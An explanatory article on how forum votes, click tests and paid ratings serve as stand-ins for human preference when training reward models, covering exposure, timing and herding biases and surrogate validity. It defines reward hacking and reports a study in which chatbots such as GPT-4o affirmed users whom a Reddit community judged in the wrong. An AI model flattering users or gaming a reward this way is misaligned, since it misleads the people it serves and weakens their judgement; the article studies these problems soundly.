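# Upvotes, downvotes and click tests as stand-ins for human preference

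## What votes and click tests record

Reddit, Stack Exchange and many other online communities let their members vote posts up or down. Publishers and app makers run click tests, showing two versions of a headline or page to different visitors and counting which version draws more clicks. Sites collect these votes and clicks mostly to decide what to display and where. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use them to train models on what people prefer. Models need this further training because learning to continue text does not teach them which of two answers people would rather have. The training requires a great many examples, and millions of votes and clicks already exist.

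Votes and clicks are easy to measure, so developers use them as surrogates for what matters, which is how much people like one text compared with another. How well they represent liking depends on what had to happen before the vote or click was logged.

### Votes, thumbs and clicks

A Reddit vote is a single tap of approval or disapproval. Reddit's score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, according to the documentation of the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a collection of Reddit comment pairs.

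On Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, the help page *Why vote* describes an upvote as a signal that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote as a signal that it contains wrong information, shows poor research or fails to communicate. According to the page, voting is also a way to move posts up and down the page, give authors the reputation points that unlock privileges, and thank them for their effort. A voter may have any of these purposes in mind, and the vote count doesn't show which.

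Stack Overflow users do not all vote on equal terms. Historically, a member needed 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, though in autumn 2025 the site opened a limited kind of "free vote" to newcomers (Stack Overflow, 2025). Under the rules described in Stack Overflow's *The value of downvoting or how Hacker News gets it wrong* (2009), downvoting also took a little reputation from the voter. The site had by then logged 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes, a ratio of about ten to one. The designers wanted members to downvote only when they felt strongly, but a score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, gives both the same weight.

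A user who clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply rates that reply alone, usually without having seen an alternative, and sees no running tally of other people's ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but the button does not record what the problem was.

A click test is a kind of A/B test, an experiment that assigns people at random to one of two versions and compares what they do. The usual measure is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the item. If a news site shows two headlines 10,000 times each, and one gets 120 clicks and the other 150, their rates are 1.2% and 1.5%. Random assignment makes the two audiences, and the hours at which they visit, alike on average, which is a large advantage over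 votes. A/B tests can also measure outcomes other than clicks. OpenAI tests new models this way on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

People click before they read, so a click records only that a headline made someone want to see more. The person may close the page a second later. Votes can also come before reading, though this is harder to see. *On reddit, roughly 500 views = 1 click* reports that one of Weinberg's essays, which he had posted to a technology forum on Reddit, got 175,000 views, over 1,100 upvotes and 310 clicks, a click-through rate of 0.18%. Even if everyone who clicked also upvoted, roughly 790 of the upvotes came from people who had not followed the link and were voting on the headline or the opinion in it.

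### Asking people instead

The alternative is to hire raters. A developer writes instructions, shows a rater two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better, often on a scale from "A by far" to "B by far". In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two replies before training. He adds that data companies deliver in weekly batches, that developers should expect to throw out a good part of the early ones, and that a contract of around $500,000 counts as small.

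A developer who pays people to compare two texts decides who answers and what question they answer, and each person sees both texts at once. On a forum, people choose whether to vote and what standard to apply, and they may have seen only one of the two comments that a dataset later pairs. They can usually also see the current score, which may sway them.

Hired raters, however, are not always reliable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had contractors compare chatbots of different sizes. The contractors' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the raters' thin instructions and incentive to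 finish quickly. An unpaid voter on a cooking forum who knows the subject may well be a better judge of a recipe. Whoever does the judging, a "chosen" text is only better than the alternative on offer, and both may be wrong.

### Score and exposure

The biggest difference between found votes and paid comparisons is exposure: how many people saw an item, and so had the chance to vote on it or click it. Suppose each person who sees a comment casts at most one vote. Then, leaving aside Reddit's extra point,

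**score = exposure × (share of viewers who upvote − share who downvote)**

Take two comments under the same post.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw it | 1,000 | 300 |
| Upvotes | 50 (5%) | 36 (12%) |
| Downvotes | 10 (1%) | 6 (2%) |
| Score | 40 | 30 |
| Net approval per viewer | 4% | 10% |

A has the higher score, although the people who saw B liked it better. If 1,000 people had seen B and voted at the same rates, its score would have been 100, and 400 viewers would have been enough to match A's score. In general, the better-liked comment gets the lower score whenever the other comment's advantage in viewers is proportionally larger than its own advantage in net approval per viewer. Here A had 3.3 times as many viewers as B, while B had 2.5 times A's net approval per viewer.

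The upvote ratio, meaning upvotes as a share of all votes cast, does not fix this. It is 83% for A and 86% for B, nearly a tie, because it leaves out the viewers who did not vote, who made up 94% of those who saw A and 86% of those who saw B. These viewers may have been indifferent, may have mildly approved, or may never vote on anything. For the same reason, the last row of the table measures willingness to vote as much as liking.

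Someone who has only the score cannot work out the net approval rate, because the score also depends on how many people saw the item. A score of 40 could come from 1,000 viewers at 4% net approval or from 400 viewers at 10%. Exposure is therefore a confounder. It changes the score, and the data do not separate its effect from the effect of liking.

Reddit does count views. When the site relaunched its statistics for posts, Adweek's *Reddit brings back Creator Stats* reported that a post's author and the forum's moderators could look up its views and upvote rate, and that the figures expired after 45 days. Engadget's *Reddit adds analytics and drafts for comments* described a similar page for comments, with views, upvotes and the ratio of upvotes to downvotes. These figures are meant for writers and moderators, and the Stanford dataset gives only each comment's score and time of posting, with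 no view count. Views are also a loose measure, since those in Weinberg's example count each appearance of the post in someone's feed, whether or not the person stopped to look. His post's net score was about 0.6% of its views, and a post with a tenth of the views would have needed over 6% to reach the same score.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Developers usually convert raw scores into preference pairs before training a language model. Each pair consists of two texts answering the same prompt and a label marking which one is preferred. The crudest rule for votes marks the text with the higher score as preferred. In the example above, this rule would wrongly choose A.

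Most systems then interpret the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that analysts also use to rank sports teams. It gives every text a number r and holds that a judge shown texts 1 and 2 will prefer text 1 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding five to both numbers doesn't change it, and a value of 3 means nothing without another text's value to compare it with.

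A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give a text such a number. As Lambert explains, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single value. They then adjust the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

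loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen text two points above the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen text two points below. The strength of the correction from each pair is one minus the probability the model gave to the observed label, so confident mistakes change the model most. Under the higher-score rule, the loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap in votes, so a comment that won by 31 to 30 gets the same label as one that won by 900 to 3.

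*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions this requires. Each reply must have a fixed true value, a judge drawn at random from the population must compare two replies after adding a personal bias to each value, and the differences between those biases must follow a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve. Ordinary preference data are also very sparse, because each reply appears in only one comparison. In a public chatbot contest that the paper cites, by contrast, 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison isn't enough to estimate a reply's value, so the reward model has to predict it from the text, using patterns it finds across many pairs.

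How many people see a comment affects its votes, and this exposure is not a judge's personal bias. If exposure were unrelated to a comment's content, it would flip some labels at random and make the model's predictions less certain, but with enough pairs the model would still recover the order of the texts. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer needs only this order to pick good outputs. The damage is worse if exposure is correlated with features of the text. Suppose short comments get written sooner and more people see them. The reward model will then learn that short comments tend to win and will score brevity as part of their value, and more data of the same kind will reinforce this error.

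The reward model then supplies the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In OpenAI's description, developers give the language model a prompt, rate its responses with the reward signals, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many repetitions, this becomes a search for responses the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Training that raises the measured signal without improving what it stands for is called reward hacking. A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several replies and keep the one with the highest reward, which is a milder form of the same search.

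### An early use of votes in training

Much of this work began with a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, published a year before ChatGPT, when comparisons by paid raters were scarce. The paper tested whether public data could give a reward model a head start. The researchers added a stage, "preference model pre-training", between ordinary language training and the final training on a small set of purpose-made comparisons.

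They built 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia pair compared a vandalised passage with the version an editor had restored, so no votes were involved. For Stack Exchange, the researchers took the base-2 logarithm of one plus the upvotes, rounded it, added a point if the asker had accepted the answer, and paired only answers whose results differed. Answers with 40 and 30 upvotes both come out at 5, so they would be paired only if the asker had accepted one of them. For Reddit, they paired comments in the same place in a thread and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They used only forums they thought well of and removed bots, but they describe no correction for when a comment appeared or how many people saw it.

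When the final training used 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, even on tasks very different from forum voting, such as ranking summaries and judging moral scenarios. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller.

The researchers got better results when they discarded the ranking and trained the model only to tell "good" texts from "bad" ones, which bears on how much the votes themselves contributed. That version scored about five percentage points higher with 500 pairs and two points higher with 5,000. They attribute this to the model having to unlearn one community's ranking when the final task ranks things differently, and a test with made-up symbols supported that explanation. In the test, the more the first ranking differed from the second, the more data the model needed, and past a certain point it did worse than a model that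 had not been trained on the first ranking.

The choice of loss also mattered. Training on the preference pairs alone helped when the final data were very scarce, but with more data it did worse than skipping the stage. The stage helped consistently only when the model also learned to imitate the preferred text word by word. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on preference labels learns trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words occur.

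## Deciding whose preference is wanted, and which kind

Askell and colleagues trained models on forum votes and concluded that the models later had to unlearn one community's ranking. A developer can avoid some of this by choosing the target audience, the people whose preference the model should serve, before collecting any data. The target audience might be home cooks for a recipe assistant, or a newspaper's subscribers for a program that writes its headlines.

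The developer also has to decide which kind of preference counts, because one person can judge the same text differently at different moments. Suppose a reader clicks on a headline out of curiosity, finds the article thin, and realises a month later that one fact in it saved her some money. The click recorded momentary interest. A rating right after reading would have recorded disapproval, and only a question a month later would have recorded her considered judgement. Votes and clicks mostly record the earlier reactions, and only from part of the audience.

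### Who votes

A browser extension logged the Reddit clicks, page loads and votes of 309 volunteers for a year from August 2015. In *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit*, Glenski and Weninger (2017) analysed 339,270 interactions between 186 of these volunteers and Reddit posts. The volunteers opened a post's content 265,239 times and its comments 43,982 times. They upvoted 27,618 times and downvoted 2,431 times, so about one interaction in eleven was a vote, and upvotes outnumbered downvotes by about eleven to one.

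Even these figures overstate how much people vote. The researchers left out the other 123 volunteers because they had fewer than ten interactions with posts, although many of them visited Reddit often and presumably read the headlines. The extension also could not log a post that someone saw and scrolled past.

In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) kept all 309 volunteers and found that about half voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. People who were more active on the site overall cast more votes. Each person can vote only once on a post, but over thousands of posts the data gives a lot of weight to someone who votes fifty times a day and none to a daily reader who never votes.

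The volunteers also voted on 30,421 posts without looking at either the content or the comments, which was 73% of the 41,540 posts that received a vote. About 31% of the voters looked before voting less than a fifth of the time, while 17% looked at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely than others to vote without looking, so discarding the busiest voters would not solve the problem. Some of these people may have read the linked article elsewhere, which the extension would have missed. This objection also applies less to comments, since Reddit normally displays a comment's text next to its voting buttons. That matters because preference datasets often consist of comments, and the volunteers cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts.

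It is harder to tell whether voters and silent readers like different things. Glenski and colleagues anonymised the logs and studied only how people voted, not what they voted for. Their participants were registered users who volunteered, and the researchers caution that opinions on Reddit do not represent those of the general public. Reddit communities also differ in what they upvote. A developer whose target audience includes silent readers therefore has no good estimate of the error from relying on voters, and would have to ask some silent readers directly.

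### The asker and the community

The person who asks a question and the people who read the answers may want different things. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they had and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the community votes on a verdict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

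In one of the study's examples, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the park's lack of bins unfortunate.

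The researchers chose only posts where the community's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate of affirmation in this set is zero. The 51% therefore measures how often the models disagreed with the community's verdict, not how much more lenient they are in general. Across all the study's prompts, which also included ordinary requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

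The researchers then ran three experiments on how users respond to affirmation, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read one reply, which either affirmed their behaviour or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set to either affirm or disapprove. People who received affirmation rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give a percentage, affirmed participants were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

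Each participant saw only one reply or one chatbot, so "preferred" here means that one group rated the affirming version higher than another group rated the alternative. In this respect, their ratings resemble a thumbs-up. A side-by-side comparison might give a different result, since participants would see in the critical reply what the affirming one had left out. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so part of the gap could come from people marking criticism down.

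A chatbot trained on the asker's approval will tend to learn to affirm the asker, while one trained on the forum's verdicts will tend to learn to side with the forum. More data of either kind will not remove this difference, because approval and verdicts are different targets. The verdicts are also an imperfect target because voters have heard only one side and may share norms that other people reject, although Cheng and colleagues found that their results held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead. In the live conversations, nobody had ruled on who was at fault, so a participant who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake. The case for harm is stronger in the imagined dilemmas, where the community had found against the person and the affirming reply moved participants away from that judgement.

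### When a surrogate is valid

Suppose the developer decides that the model should give advice that turns out to help. That outcome is slow and expensive to measure, so votes or ratings will have to stand in for it. Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem, because a trial that waits for heart attacks or deaths can take many years, while a blood test takes days. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if testing for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a person received adds no further information about the true outcome:

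P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate)

For a website, the "treatment" is whatever the developer changes, such as the style of a headline or the model that writes the replies.

Correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome is a much weaker condition. For example, a news site might run three articles under plain headlines and then under teasing ones, and somehow count the readers who were glad to have read each article.

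| Headline style | Clicks per 1,000 showings (three articles) | Satisfied readers per 1,000 showings | Average clicks | Average satisfied readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10, 20, 30 | 8, 16, 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Teasing | 20, 30, 40 | 8, 12, 16 | 30 | 12 |

Within each style, the number of clicks perfectly predicts the number of satisfied readers, because exactly 80% of people who click a plain headline end up satisfied, and 40% of those who click a teasing one. Over all six rows of data, the correlation is still positive, at about 0.57. But switching from plain to teasing headlines raises clicks by half and cuts the number of satisfied readers by a quarter, so an editor who saw only the clicks would choose the wrong style.

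*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) draws the same situation as a graph with two straight lines of different slope, one for each treatment. A high correlation within each group shows that the points lie close to that group's line. It does not show that the two lines coincide, which Prentice's criterion requires. The paper gives hormone replacement therapy as a real example. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed it would protect women's hearts. But a randomised trial found that the combined oestrogen and progestin treatment increased cardiac events, presumably because it also affects the body in other ways, such as making blood more likely to clot.

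Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes together with the true outcome, and the treatment makes the true outcome worse. As VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, pointed out, it can arise even when the correlation is strong. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates three conditions from earlier work that together rule the paradox out. In the headline example, they would be:

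- Under either style, articles with more clicks have at least as many satisfied readers.
- Teasing headlines get at least as many clicks across the whole range, from the least clicked articles to the most clicked.
- Among articles with the same number of clicks, those with teasing headlines satisfy at least as many readers as those with plain ones.

The example meets the first two conditions and fails the third. At 20 clicks, a plain headline yields 16 satisfied readers and a teasing one 8. The editor could check the second condition with a click test, but checking the third requires data on how satisfied readers are with each style.

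Prentice's own criterion is stricter still, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A developer can instead measure the true outcome on a small sample and check how far the stand-in misses it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed a way to do this for language models, with an AI judge's scores as the stand-in. They collect the true outcome for a small share of replies and fit a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected outcome. Then, for each new model, they collect a few more true outcomes and test whether the curve's errors still average zero. If not, the developer must refit the curve or stop reporting absolute results for that model.

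They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, with five versions of a chatbot system. The curve carried over well to three variants of the original system but failed for a fourth, which the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful. That variant's true outcomes averaged 0.31 below the prediction. With true outcomes for only 5% of the replies, the procedure ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. But the "true outcome" was a score from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistics without showing that the scores match what people value.

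Repeating the test for each new model is especially important when developers train on the votes. A correlation between votes and quality on a forum describes texts that people wrote before anyone used those votes as a training target. A model trained on the votes produces different texts, for which the correlation may no longer hold. Landesberg and Narayan give the reply "You're absolutely right!" as an example of text that can score well on an easily collected measure and still be of little value to the user.

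### What people choose and what they want

A developer who settles on the user's own preference still has to decide whether to infer it from behaviour. Economists call a preference inferred from people's choices a revealed preference, and most websites rely on it when they treat more clicks or longer visits as a sign that users are happier. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this assumption can fail even on a site that cares only about its users' welfare. In the paper's example, a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The host would be less likely to be wrong if the bowl had held salad.

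Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a thoughtful self, "system 2". The user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. While its interest lasts, items are worth v on average, and the user gives up W by not doing something else.

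A visit then has two phases. The thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user on the site for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self foresees this and the user stays away. The following figures use these formulas with W = 1 and v = 1.6, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.6 and each unwanted item a loss of 1.

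| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Interest lasts longer (q = 0.857, p = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
| More compulsive (q = 0.8, p = 0.667) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.0 |
| More compulsive still (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The site observes only the length of the visit. An A/B test would show the same 40% increase for the change that made the user better off and for the one that took away two-thirds of the benefit. Random assignment does not help, because it does not show why one group stayed longer. If the site keeps making its content more compulsive, visits lengthen until the benefit reaches zero, and the user quits if the content becomes any more compulsive. The site's data would show steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

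According to Kleinberg and colleagues, longer visits and greater benefit can rise together, up to a point, if the items that are hardest to resist are also the more valuable ones. Whether behaviour is a good guide therefore depends on the content, and the site needs some information from outside the visit to tell whether it is. The researchers also count only the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones, so the impulsive self's pleasure in an item adds nothing to the benefit. Someone who disagrees, and thinks idle enjoyment is worth having for its own sake, would put the damage lower.

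### An engagement-ranked feed against users' own ratings

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. Participants saw all the tweets in shuffled order and were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter, among other questions.

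Participants rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and left participants feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that the same algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

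Time on the site therefore clearly favoured the algorithm, while users' own ratings gave it little support overall and went against it on politics. This fits the view that the value of engagement data depends on the kind of content, with political tweets more like the chips than the salad, but it counts against the stronger claim that engagement ranking generally gives people what they do not want. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the comparison covers a single moment, so it cannot show how users would have rated either feed after months of use.

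### Stated preferences can mislead too

One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-ranking each participant's twenty or so tweets according to the participant's own answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. A site that ranked by these answers might therefore show people more of what they already believe.

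This result is tentative, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group when the groups were racial or religious. People may, on reflection, endorse favouring their own political side, in which case asking them more carefully would not remove that preference.

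The chatbot experiments raise a similar problem for ratings. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot's responses after reading the reply or finishing the conversation, and answered direct questions about quality and trust. They still favoured the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship, and they often described affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Users cannot mark a reply down for an omission they don't know about, so replacing clicks with a satisfaction survey would not have exposed the problem.

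One response is to add a standard that does not come from users' ratings. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets without hostility above others that users wanted equally, the feed contained much less hostility towards the other side and did not show readers more from their own side. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) later compared three feeds over two months and roughly 20 million posts: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. They found that the third feed cut exposure to toxic content while users continued to enjoy the platform.

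In both cases, the researchers decided that hostility or toxicity should count against a post. A developer who would rather leave such decisions to the target audience can ask people some weeks later whether the advice helped, or ask audience members who have no stake in the dispute. Both methods cost far more per answer than a vote, so they suit the small checking sample that Landesberg and Narayan recommend better than the millions of labels needed for training.

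## How time, position and earlier votes change a score

Factors other than how much people like a comment can change its score. When a comment is posted limits how many people can see it, its position on the page affects how many of them do, and the score already shown beside it may sway how they vote. Researchers have measured all of these effects, mostly on Reddit and similar sites, and in the most convincing studies they did so by casting votes at random.

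### Timing

Early comments collect votes for longer. Suppose four comments arrive in a thread one hour apart, and 12 people vote in each hour, each choosing at random among the comments already there. On average, the first comment gets all 12 votes in the first hour, then 6, 4 and 3, and ends with 25 of the 48 votes. The others end with 13, 7 and 3. The first comment gets over eight times as many votes as the last, even though the voters had no preference.

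*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 96,123 posts from 11 Reddit mental health forums, with about 3.16 million direct replies. It compared each reply's share of the upvotes with the share it would have received in a simulation where voters arrived evenly over time and picked replies at random. Early replies did better in the simulation because they had longer to collect votes, but the first 30% of replies to a post got more real upvotes than this head start could explain.

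The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate every reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice. Replies from the first half hour scored lower than those from the second half hour on all seven, and most ratings stayed level after the first hour. The top-ranked reply under a post averaged 5.63, about the same as an ordinary reply, while the reply that GPT-4 rated highest averaged 7.83. Over the whole dataset, replies with more upvotes tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.08.

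GPT-4's ratings are not readers' preferences, and someone in distress may give more weight to a quick, plain answer than these criteria do. The simulation also assumes that voters arrive at an even rate. About 93% of the replies came within a day of the post, and if voters were bunched in the same way, early replies would gain more than the simulation allows, even without any further bias. Ye and colleagues think the surplus probably arises because early replies appear higher on the page. That is plausible, but their comparison cannot separate this effect from that of a rush of early voters.

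The time of day matters too. On r/aww, a Reddit forum for pictures of cute animals, posts made around 6 a.m. US Eastern time averaged a score of about 64, and those made around 7 a.m. about 93. Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017) dealt with this in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* by comparing only posts that appeared on the same forum at nearly the same time. They built almost 120,000 pairs from six picture forums. The maximum gap between paired posts was 30 seconds on the two busiest forums and between 15 minutes and two hours on the others. In every pair, the higher-scoring post led by at least 20 points and had at least twice the other's score.

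Timing then stopped predicting the winner. Always choosing the earlier post was right between 48.6% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the forum. A small neural network given the minute, hour, weekday and year of both posts did no better than guessing.

Hessel and colleagues had considered a simpler correction, dividing each score by the average score of posts from the surrounding hour. But one hit raises that average and makes everything posted around the same time look bad. On r/FoodPorn, a forum for food photographs, only 44% of posts had even five others in the window to average.

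Pairing posts by time removes the average advantage of posting at a good hour, but two paired posts can still get very different scores. Two captioned pictures of cats went up on r/aww 13 seconds apart, and one got over 1,600 upvotes while the other got fewer than 20. The researchers' best model of images and captions picked the winner in 63% to 68% of pairs, and people guessing the winners in a small sample were right 60% to 73% of the time. Content therefore matters even when timing is equal. The remaining differences may come from luck with early votes or from something in the content that the models and the guessers missed.

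### Position

Sites sort comments by votes so that readers find good ones quickly. But this also means more people read the comments that already have the most votes. Some of those readers upvote them, which helps keep them at the top.

Reddit ranks each comment only against other replies to the same post or comment, so a reply's visibility depends on both its own rank and the rank of the comment it answers. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often drew thousands, which left many comments with little chance of being seen or voted on.

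Readers can choose between several orders. "Top" sorts by votes received. "Best", the default, sorts by the proportion of votes that are upvotes, with an allowance for small numbers. Without that allowance, a comment with a single upvote would beat one with 99 upvotes and one downvote. In the code that Reddit published until 2017, the site worked out a range within which the true proportion probably lies and sorted by the bottom of that range. For a comment with n votes, of which a proportion p are upvotes, the formula is

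value = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.28

A comment with one upvote scores 0.38, one with 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes scores 0.72, and one with five upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.75. A late comment with a handful of upvotes can therefore overtake an older one with many mixed votes, which would be impossible under "top". Older comments still have some advantage, because a new comment needs several people to find it and vote, and if two comments have the same proportion of upvotes, the one with more votes ranks higher. Ye and colleagues say this order and "top" often give very similar results.

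Reddit also favors early comments when it breaks ties, because it puts the older one first. Many replies in the mental health forums had the same number of upvotes, and under this rule the top tenth of replies had lower quality ratings than the next tenth. When Ye and colleagues put tied replies in random order instead, the top tenth had higher ratings than the next. They only re-sorted replies by their final counts, so they could not tell what would have happened if readers had seen the new order from the start.

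Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, estimated how a post's rank affects the rate of new comments. They recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, every two minutes for 11 months, and analysed 10,000 of the posts. Because rank and activity affect each other, they matched posts that were alike in age, title, rank and comment rate, among other things, and compared those that then moved up with those that did not. Climbing at least one place increased the rate of new comments by 8%, and climbing five or more increased it by 10%. Getting more than 11 comments in ten minutes, in turn, raised the odds of moving up by about 11%.

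These effects are small but can compound, since the average post spent about six hours in the top 100 and changed rank every seven or eight minutes. The study counted the comments that followed a climb, but not the votes. Matching also balances only the factors the researchers recorded, so if a news event was about to make a post popular anyway, the study may attribute the event's effect to the climb.

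### Earlier votes

Herding is voting that follows the votes already visible. It is hard to detect by watching a site, because a good comment will get upvotes early and late anyway. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by assigning the first vote at random. Their experiment included 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers upvoted 4,049 comments on arrival, downvoted 1,942 and left the other 95,290 alone.

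The first person to see a comment with the planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untreated comment. The upvoted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average, and MIT News reported that they were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes but also upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the final rating hardly changed.

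According to Glenski and Weninger, the site listed comments by recency, so a planted vote did not move a comment up the page. The 25% effect must have come from what readers saw next to the comment. Taylor's summary of the experiment on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), describes two ways this happened. A planted vote drew attention and led more people to vote, and most votes on this site were upvotes anyway. It also changed the proportion of upvotes people gave, so some of them did rate the comment differently. The researchers found little evidence for a third explanation, that upvoted comments attract more generous voters.

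Herding varied by topic. Planted upvotes raised comments' ratings under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Herding also depended on whether the reader counted the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. A developer therefore can't correct for it by taking the same percentage off every score.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do change a post's position. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. It voted after a random delay of up to an hour and checked the score four days later. The three groups contained 93,019 posts in total, and the researchers subtracted their own votes before comparing scores.

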